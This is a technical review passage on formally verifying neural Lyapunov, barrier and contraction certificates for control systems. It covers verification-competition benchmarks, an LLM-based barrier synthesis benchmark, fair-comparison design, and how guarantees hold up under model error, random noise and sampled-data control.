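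Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, describe a Lyapunov benchmark built on the planar quadrotor. It has two controllers, one that reads the full state and one that reads sensor measurements and estimates the state with a small extra network. Both come with a quadratic Lyapunov function. The benchmark has 20 problems per controller, and each is to prove the Lyapunov condition on a random box inside the original region.

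For the first controller, the boxes span half the range of every variable, and the limit is 100 seconds. For the second, they span 30%, and the limit is 200 seconds. With at least six variables, a box spanning half of each range covers less than 2% of the region's volume. Even without overlapping, 20 such boxes would cover less than a third of the region, so a perfect score would not certify the controller.

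By 2026 the quadrotor benchmark had replaced the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. This removes the sines and cosines, which many verifiers cannot handle. The controller and the Lyapunov function V come from the training method of Shi and colleagues. Each of the 80 problems covers the states where V lies between two random levels, and the average time limit is just under 30 seconds.

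Ladner and colleagues also report on cersyve, a safety benchmark that combines a barrier-like certificate, the dynamics, the constraints and the controller into one ReLU network. The verifier has to prove that the certificate respects the constraints and that its safe set is forward invariant, at every state in a bounded space. The 2026 contest scored 12 of these certificates, half of them invalid. The table shows how many problems each tool settled correctly in the two benchmarks.

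| Tool | Lyapunov: proved | Lyapunov: disproved | Safety: proved | Safety: disproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 68 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Vibecheck | 68 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| NeuralSAT | No result | No result | 6 | 6 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| CORA | No result | No result | 5 | 6 |
| ACT | No result | No result | 3 | 6 |
| NNV | 0 | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| SuperSimple, SobolBox, n2v | No result | No result | 0 | 6 |
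| nnenum | No result | No result | 0 | 3 |
| Agate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Proving a certificate was much harder than finding a violation. Only two tools proved any of the Lyapunov problems. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that never splits a region, found all six violations among the safety certificates but proved none of the valid ones. Agate lost points in both benchmarks because a late bug made its counterexamples invalid.

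Vibecheck matched the contest's overall winner, α,β-CROWN, on both benchmarks and gave no wrong answers in the main track. A team at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

The Lyapunov proofs apply to a ReLU network that approximates the quadrotor's dynamics. They would extend to the original equations only with a bound on the approximation error and enough margin in the proofs to cover it. The 12 violations also concern the network, so they do not show that the controller fails on the original equations.

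The 2026 benchmark descriptions do not include a contraction metric. The contest's new problem format, VNN-LIB 2.0, should make one easier to add because it allows several copies of a network in one problem, and the discrete-time contraction condition compares two states under the same controller.

### BarrierBench

*BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 linear and nonlinear systems with one to eight states, including both continuous-time and discrete-time models. Each task is to find a barrier function that separates a set of starting states from a set of unsafe states. For 68 of the systems, the solver must also find a controller.

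Taheri and colleagues used the benchmark to test large language models. In their full system, one agent looks for similar problems the system has already solved, another proposes a formula, and a third checks it. The check starts with 5,000 sampled states and ends with an SMT solver, so every successful formula is formally proved. When a check fails, the system returns the violated conditions to the model, which tries again.

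| Model | Solved with a single prompt | Solved with the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 17 of 100 | 46 of 100 |

Both models are more than a year old, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform. Claude Sonnet 4's first proposal was correct for 49 of the 90 solved problems. The search for similar problems probably helped, which would mean that the benchmark's systems resemble one another.

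Some of the problems are also easy. One is the discrete-time system

x₁⁺ = x₁ + 0.01(−100x₁ − x₂), x₂⁺ = x₂ + 0.01(x₁ − 100x₂),

where the plus sign marks the next state. The terms in x₁ cancel in the first equation and those in x₂ cancel in the second, which leaves x₁⁺ = −0.01x₂ and x₂⁺ = 0.01x₁. Every step therefore brings the state 100 times closer to the origin, and the disc x₁² + x₂² ≤ 0.5 is an obvious safe set. Another example is a four-state system with a separate, unlimited input for each state, which is far more control than a quadrotor or a cartpole has.

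The score is the number of problems solved, so a barrier that barely contains the starting states counts as much as one that covers every safe state. The benchmark's success rates therefore show how often a method finds a certificate, but not which method is less conservative.

### The survey's case studies

Dawson and colleagues explain all three kinds of certificate in their survey, but their two main case studies cover only Lyapunov and barrier functions. They say they chose these two because they are common in the literature, and they refer readers to the tutorial by Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine for contraction.

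In the first case study, a seven-state car model has to follow a reference path. The model comes from the CommonRoad benchmarks for automated driving and includes tyre friction and the shift of weight between the axles during acceleration. A quadratic program computes the steering and acceleration from a neural control Lyapunov function. Training first fits the network to the quadratic Lyapunov function of a linearised car, then continues on the nonlinear model. It uses two extreme references, full steering to the left and to the right, and the controller then follows other paths in simulation.

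The second case study is a ground robot that has to reach a beacon in a cluttered room, using lidar to measure its distance to obstacles. The barrier function and the Lyapunov function take sensor readings as inputs instead of the robot's position. If the two conflict, the controller suspends the Lyapunov condition and moves around the obstacle at a constant level of safety until it can make progress again. Dawson and colleagues trained the networks in a single simulated room, then ran the robot in unfamiliar rooms and on hardware, where it avoided an obstacle thrown in front of it.

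The survey also has a smaller worked example for each kind of certificate, and each uses a different system:

| Certificate | System | States | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov | Inverted pendulum | 2 | 10,000 states |
| Barrier | Spacecraft that must stay neither too close to a target nor too far from it | 6 | 100,000 states |
| Contraction | Ground vehicle that imitates a slow planner | 3 | 10,000 combinations of state, reference and expert input |

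These examples show how to train each kind of certificate. They can't be used to compare the kinds, because any difference in the results could come from the system rather than the certificate.

### Two pendulums with the same name

Two studies that use the same system may still report numbers for different problems. The table compares the large-torque pendulum setting from the two-stage Lyapunov study by Li and colleagues with the pendulum in Davydov's contraction study.

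| Setting | Li and colleagues | Davydov |
|---|---|---|
| Torque limit | The larger of two limits | Four times the largest torque that gravity exerts |
| Smooth units | Tanh and sigmoid | Softplus |
| States considered | A box that grows during training, up to 30 radians and 120 radians per second in one run | A rectangle of ±160 degrees and ±5.33 radians per second |
| Size of the region | 2,946.5 | 59.5 |
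| How the proof works | α,β-CROWN checks the finished networks, in 3.64 seconds in one run | A training loss of zero is itself the proof |
| What the proof shows | Every trajectory from the region enters a small set around the target and stays there | Gaps between neighbouring trajectories never grow while the trajectories stay in the rectangle |

The Lyapunov region looks about 50 times as large, but the ratio means very little. The Lyapunov region's area includes some physical states more than once, and the rectangle is not forward invariant. The Lyapunov region also includes speeds that Davydov left out of the rectangle.

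The torque limit affects which states any certificate can cover. Suppose a pendulum must stay within 45 degrees of upright, and its motor can supply half the largest torque that gravity exerts. Gravity's torque grows with the sine of the angle, so the motor can hold the pendulum still only up to 30 degrees. A pendulum at rest at 40 degrees will fall past 45 whatever the controller does, so no valid barrier function can include that state. Davydov's motor is eight times as strong, and can keep a pendulum that starts at rest anywhere within the 45 degrees from leaving that range.

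In the two-stage study, the average region with the large torque is 2.5 times as large as with the small torque. The earlier method by Yang and colleagues gave the opposite result, with volumes of 70.6 for the large torque and 217.3 for the small one. A stronger motor can do everything a weaker one can, so its best possible region cannot be smaller. The training or its settings must have made the large-torque region smaller in the earlier method.

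The choice of time model also affects which regions a study can use. The discrete-time contraction study uses steps of 0.05 seconds. At 120 radians per second, the highest speed in the two-stage study's box, a pendulum would turn 6 radians in one step, almost a full turn. A discrete-time certificate with this step would not cover the pendulum's motion between steps, so the two studies' regions are not simply interchangeable.

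Time limits affect which problems count as solved. The contest allows less than half a minute for a typical Lyapunov problem, Yarbrough and colleagues stopped rival verifiers after an hour, and the two-stage study's cartpole proof ran for 21 hours. Verifiers also improve from year to year, so an older timing may make a certificate look harder to verify than it is now. In Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the α,β-CROWN team reports a technique that cuts the running time on neural Lyapunov functions by more than half.

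Together, these effects can make a large difference to verification time, as the planar quadrotor shows. α,β-CROWN settled all 80 of the contest's ring problems within their short time limits, but needed more than two days for one thin shell in the two-stage study. The contest models the dynamics with a ReLU network and uses a certificate trained to be easy to verify, while the two-stage study uses the quadrotor's continuous-time equations and a much larger region.

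### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

The pendulum is a good system for a controlled comparison. It has only two state variables, so long simulations from a fine grid of initial states can closely approximate which initial states stay safe and which converge. All three kinds of certificate already have results on it.

The comparison should fix the pendulum's mass, length and damping, the torque limit, the range of states and the time model. It should also include a constraint, such as a maximum angle, because without one there is no safety property for a barrier function to certify. The certificates should use networks of the same size and unit type, with the same training time, verifier, computer and time limit for the proof.

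Choosing a fair controller for the comparison is harder, because one trained together with a Lyapunov function may suit Lyapunov functions better than contraction metrics. One solution is to train three controllers, each alongside a different kind of certificate, then freeze them and try to certify each one with all three kinds, which gives nine combinations. Any differences between certificates on the same controller are then due to the certificates, while comparing across controllers shows how much the training favoured one kind.

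Only regions that are formally proved and forward invariant should count, with each physical state counted once. For contraction, the region must also contain the paths between trajectories. The barrier region should be divided by the set of all states from which the controller keeps the pendulum within its limits. The Lyapunov and contraction regions should be divided by the set of states from which the pendulum also converges. These fractions measure how much the search and the verifier lose. Dividing all three regions by the same safe set would add the loss from requiring convergence.

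The comparison should also include a quadratic Lyapunov function, a constant metric and a hand-derived barrier as simple baselines. A network that certifies no more of the state space than these do adds training time without any benefit.

Each combination needs several random seeds, and a failed run should count as a region of zero volume. Counting failures this way would reduce the average volume for the best earlier cartpole result, where only one run in five succeeded, from 0.93 to 0.19.

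With five seeds, the nine combinations make 45 runs. The slowest pendulum proof in these studies, for a contraction metric, took 5.8 hours. Even if every proof took that long, one computer could finish them all in 11 days, not counting training.

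## Does the guarantee hold when the model is wrong?

A proof covers the equations in the model, and no machine follows its equations exactly. A drone may carry an extra payload, a car's brakes may be worn, and in data-driven control the equations may come from a trained network. Write the true closed loop as

dx/dt = F(x) + d(x),

where F is the model in the proof and d is the model error. A certificate survives if its inequality holds with enough slack to absorb d.

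### Lyapunov and barrier functions

Along the true dynamics, V changes at the rate ∇V · F + ∇V · d. If d is never larger than δ₀, the second term is at most ‖∇V‖δ₀, so V still decreases wherever

−∇V · F > ‖∇V‖δ₀.

Multiplying the Lyapunov function V by ten doesn't make the certificate tolerate more model error, because V's rate of decrease under the model and its gradient both grow tenfold. Dividing the rate of decrease by ‖∇V‖ gives the speed at which the model's state crosses the level curves of V inwards, and the certificate tolerates model error up to that speed at each state.

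For the running example, dx/dt = −x + x³ with V = x², the inward speed is |x|(1 − x²). This speed is zero at the target and at x = ±1, and has a maximum of 0.385 between them.

| Largest error δ₀ | Starting states covered, up to | State ends up within |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (not included) | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.946 | 0.101 |
| 0.3 | 0.786 | 0.339 |
| 0.39 | None | No guarantee |

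These limits are exact, because a constant error of 0.1 creates rest points at 0.101 and 0.946. Under a constant error of 0.39, even a state that starts at 0 goes to infinity.

Wei and colleagues include the worst-case error term in the training loss, using a known error bound that may vary with the state. A varying bound helps because many errors vanish at the target. If the error in the example is at most 0.1|x|, V decreases wherever 1 − x² > 0.1, so every state that starts within 0.94 of the target still converges to it.

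For a barrier function, the condition becomes

∇h · F − ‖∇h‖δ₀ ≥ −αh.

The condition is easy to meet well inside the safe set, where h is large, so the slack matters mostly near the edge. With h = 1 − x², there is no slack at the edge, because the model is at rest at x = ±1 and any outward error there pushes the state out. With h = 0.81 − x², the safe set ends at x = ±0.9, where the model moves inward at a speed of 0.171. The state therefore stays inside this set, which is a tenth smaller, for any model error up to 0.171.

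The car's barrier, h = p − v²/10, assumes braking at 5 m/s², so it leaves no margin when the car has to brake fully. If a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², the barrier has to be p − v²/8, and at 10 m/s the car needs 12.5 m to stop instead of 10 m. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses counterexample-guided training to find barriers that allow for bounded disturbances in this way.

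### Contraction needs a bound on the slope

Model error affects a contraction metric in two ways. The state moves differently, so M changes at a different rate along the trajectory. The Jacobian also changes from J to J + D, where D contains the partial derivatives of d. The left side of the contraction inequality therefore gains the terms

Σₖ (∂M/∂xₖ)dₖ + DᵀM + MD.

Preciado turns this into a test. Suppose the model satisfies the inequality with margin η, so that every eigenvalue of Ṁ + JᵀM + MJ + 2λM is at most −η. Let δ₀ bound the size of d, δ₁ the size of D, b the size of M, and μ₁ the rate at which M varies with the state. If

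η > μ₁δ₀ + 2bδ₁,

then M is also a contraction metric for the true system, with rate λ + (η − μ₁δ₀ − 2bδ₁)/(2b).

Preciado applies the test to the two-state polynomial system from the training experiments, with the error d = 0.25δ(x₂², x₁x₂), where the scale δ can vary. The certified values are η = 0.0386, b = 5.94 and μ₁ = 1.87, and the error bounds are δ₀ = 1.42δ and δ₁ = 1.23δ. The error then costs

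1.87 × 1.42δ + 2 × 5.94 × 1.23δ = 2.66δ + 14.61δ = 17.27δ,

so the metric tolerates δ up to 0.0386/17.27, or about 0.0022. At that scale the error is at most 0.0032, in a region where the state's speed reaches 6.3. The slope of the error accounts for 85% of the cost.

The inequality held at every sampled state up to four times this scale. This suggests that the bound is loose, though it doesn't prove contraction there. The bound adds up worst cases that may occur at different states and in different directions. The constant metric with 12 and 1 on its diagonal does slightly better on the same test. Its margin is 0.082 and μ₁ is zero, so it tolerates δ up to about 0.0028.

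A model error can be small everywhere and still have a steep slope. If the error in the running example is d = 0.01 sin(200x), its magnitude never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 2 at x = 0. The Jacobian there becomes −1 + 2 = 1, so nearby trajectories move apart. The true system has two stable rest points, at about 0.0095 and −0.0095. The Lyapunov function still guarantees that trajectories end up within about 0.01 of the target. No contraction metric can cover that neighbourhood, because trajectories that settle at different rest points stay about 0.019 apart.

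A constant model error doesn't change the slope of the dynamics and acts like a constant command added to the controller. Under a constant metric, trajectories that stay in the region therefore still converge to each other, but they settle at a shifted point.

Contraction also gives a weaker guarantee that needs only δ₀. It bounds the distance between a true trajectory and a model trajectory. Contraction shrinks this distance at rate λ while the model error adds to it, so the distance eventually settles below √(b/a)δ₀/λ, where a is the lower bound on M. For the running example on the interval up to 0.5, with M = 1, λ = 0.25 and δ₀ = 0.01, the bound is 0.04. For a drone that has to stay near a planned path, this guarantee may be enough.

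### Why a good fit is not enough

A model fitted to data usually comes with a measure of how well it matches the samples, but that measure doesn't limit the slope of the error between samples. If an engineer sampled the example at multiples of π/200, about 0.016 apart, the sine error would be zero at every sample.

A nearly exact fit to the data can still leave little margin. In Preciado's test, a quadratic model fitted to 300 points on noiseless trajectories had an average error of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ on the derivative data, but the certified error bounds over the whole region, δ₀ = 0.00050 and δ₁ = 0.00047, used up 95% of the margin of 0.005.

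The cause was the data, because the program estimated each derivative from positions 0.01 time units before and after the point, which gives a slightly wrong value. For this system the error is a quadratic function of the state, so the model reproduced it almost perfectly. The error grows with the square of the time step, so a step of 0.02 would have quadrupled it and broken the guarantee, while the fit would have looked just as good. Preciado could compute the bounds only because the true equations were known.

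### Proven error bounds for learned models

When the true equations are known but too hard for a verifier to handle, a neural network can replace them. Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) prove in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* that such a network N stays within a chosen distance ε of the true function f at every state of a region. Within that region, every true trajectory is then also a trajectory of dx/dt = N(x) + d, where each component of d is at most ε in magnitude. A Lyapunov or barrier function that holds for the network's model under every such error d therefore also holds for the true system.

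Their program replaces f with a certified Taylor bound on each box of states, as Vertovec and colleagues do. The verifier Marabou then checks the network against that bound, and the program splits any box where the check is inconclusive. For a seven-state spacecraft model and a network with three layers of 64 units, the proof took 95 seconds, while dReal ran for more than an hour. The verification contest's quadrotor benchmark has no such bound.

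The same program found errors that ordinary validation had missed. One network, which predicts 50 future states at once, had a mean squared error of 0.002 on validation data, so its typical error was about 0.045. But the program found 29 counterexamples where the error exceeded the tolerance of 0.1. It certified the other 99.03% of the region, so a controller could be restricted to the certified part.

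These bounds limit the value of the error but not its slope, so they don't meet the requirements of Preciado's test. They also bound a network's error relative to equations or another network, not a physical machine. Vertovec and colleagues can put a neural model of the dynamics directly into their barrier verifier, but the proof then applies only to that model.

### Certificates from data

If the equations are unknown, the proof needs another assumption. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* assumes that the dynamics are an unknown matrix times a known list of terms Z(x, u). For a pendulum, the list is the angle, the velocity, the sine of the angle and the torque. Without noise, enough varied measurements determine the matrix exactly.

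With noise, many matrices fit the data, and the Lyapunov function has to work for all of them. Let w be the weights that express the current values of the terms as a combination of the recorded ones, and let Δ bound the total noise in the recorded derivatives. The condition is

2∇V · F + α‖∇VΔ‖² + ‖w‖²/α < 0,

where F is the fitted closed loop and α is a positive constant that the program trains along with the networks. The two added terms cover the worst noise the bound allows. Since every term on the list is zero at the target, the model error vanishes there too, so the certificate can prove convergence to the target itself.

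For a pendulum with 50 samples and noise of up to 0.01 in each derivative, dReal proved the condition over ±3.14 radians and ±2 radians per second, except in a small ball around the target. Inside the ball, the convergence argument uses the largest second derivatives found at densely sampled points, so it is not fully proved there. More data doesn't automatically help, because the bound on total noise grows with the number of samples, though the method still worked with 1,000.

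*k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (Wooding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the barrier counterpart. It uses one noise-free trajectory of a discrete-time system and a complete list of the terms that can appear in the system's dynamics. The barrier B must be at most zero at the starting states, rise by at most ε in any single step, and be no higher after k steps than before them. On any trajectory from a starting state, B therefore stays at or below (k − 1)ε, which is 0.2 when k = 3 and ε = 0.1. B must be above that limit at every unsafe state. An SMT solver checks these conditions at every state.

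Both guarantees assume that the model's list of terms can describe the machine. If a joint has dry friction, which jumps when the velocity changes sign, and the list contains only smooth terms, no matrix makes the model match the machine, so the proof applies to a different system.

### Random disturbances

Wind gusts and sensor noise may have no useful worst case, so some researchers model them as random. Su, De Sterck and Liu (2025), in *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems*, consider systems driven by continuous random noise of strength σ(x). The average rate of change of V is then

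LV = ∇V · F + ½ Tr(σᵀHσ),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of V. Noise can raise V on average even if it pushes equally in all directions, because V curves upwards.

If V is positive and LV negative everywhere in the set V < c except at the target, the state stays in the set and converges with probability at least

1 − V(x₀)/c,

where x₀ is the starting state. V falls on average, so if it starts at a tenth of c, it has at most one chance in ten of ever reaching c.

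For the running example with noise of strength 0.5x, LV = x²(2x² − 1.75), which is negative when x² < 0.875. The guaranteed probability is 90% from x = 0.3 but 7% from x = 0.9. Under a random disturbance, the guarantee therefore varies across the certified region, and states near the edge have almost no guarantee.

Su and colleagues train a Lyapunov function V on a version of Zubov's equation that includes the noise, then prove the Lyapunov conditions with an SMT solver. The regions they certified were larger than those from sum-of-squares programming. The convergence result requires the noise to vanish at the target. Otherwise, they can prove only that the state probably reaches a small set around the target.

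### A quadrotor in the wind

Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Barriers*, tested a safety filter on a real 38-gram quadrotor flying a figure of eight near two obstacles in a 7.6 m/s wind. A neural network models the wind's effect, and the filter corrects the input 100 times a second. The system updates the network twice a second during flight, so it needs no data from earlier flights.

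The filter requires the barrier condition to hold for every model error within a bound D. The program sets D by conformal prediction, a statistical method that computes the network's errors on measurements it was not trained on. It then picks a value that a chosen share of those errors stay below, giving more weight to recent ones. When the wind changes, the errors and D grow, and the filter becomes more conservative until the network adapts.

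Thrust doesn't directly affect the rate at which the distance to an obstacle changes, so the method applies the barrier condition to dh/dt + αh instead of h. This can bring derivatives of the learned model into the condition, so knowing only the size of the model's error may not be enough to guarantee safety with barriers of this type.

The resulting guarantee is probabilistic and assumes that the dynamics and the trajectory vary smoothly. The probability applies to the error bound at a given state, not to a whole flight. With 99% confidence at each step, the bound could fail about once a second on average, though a failure wouldn't necessarily cause a collision. The flight shows that the method can run on a tiny aircraft in real turbulence, which a simulation can't show. Neither this flight nor the quadcopter flights by So and colleagues tested a formally proved neural certificate.

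### Inputs that change in steps

A continuous-time proof assumes that the controller updates the control input at every instant, but a computer reads the state once every T seconds and holds the input constant between readings.

When the car is 12 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, the barrier condition with h = p − v²/10 and α = 5 allows it to coast (u = 0). If the computer holds that input for 0.5 seconds, the car is 7 m from the wall and needs 10 m to stop, so a crash is unavoidable. With the same barrier and model, holding the input for only 0.1 seconds leaves the car 11 m from the wall, a metre more than it needs to stop.

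*Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) adds a margin to the barrier condition to account for what can happen between control updates. A larger margin requires stronger control, so the paper looks for small ones. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) limits the change in the barrier function h between updates to at most GMT, where G bounds the gradient of h, M bounds the speed of the state, and T is the time between updates. Choosing inputs that keep h at least GMT at every update is therefore enough for safety.

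For the car at speeds up to 10 m/s, G is √5 and M is √125, so the margin is 25T. That is 2.5 m at ten updates per second and 0.25 m at a hundred, so faster updates reduce conservatism.

*Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that an adjusted controller can keep the system in the original safe set if it updates fast enough. The result excludes states where the input has no effect on the barrier function h, because adjusting the controller can't help there. *Safety-Critical Control Synthesis for Unknown Sampled-Data Systems via Control Barrier Functions* (2021) handles both unknown dynamics and inputs held constant between updates, using a finite data set and assumed limits on how fast the dynamics vary.

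Holding the control input constant between updates can also break a stability guarantee. In the running example, holding u = −x for T seconds multiplies a small state by about 1 − T. At T = 2.5 that factor is −1.5, so the state changes sign at each update and grows, although V = x² proves convergence in continuous time. *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)* (2025) allows the interval between updates to vary within known limits. It adds a term to the Lyapunov function that returns to the same value at every update, so the original function must fall from one update to the next but may rise in between.

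Discrete-time certificates directly describe inputs that are held constant over each time step, but they don't cover the states between samples, and their models can also be approximate. The common approximation x + T·F(x) for the next state, where T is the length of the step, ignores how the velocity changes during the step, which adds an error of about half the acceleration times T². An engineer has to count this error, along with the errors in F, against the certificate's margin.
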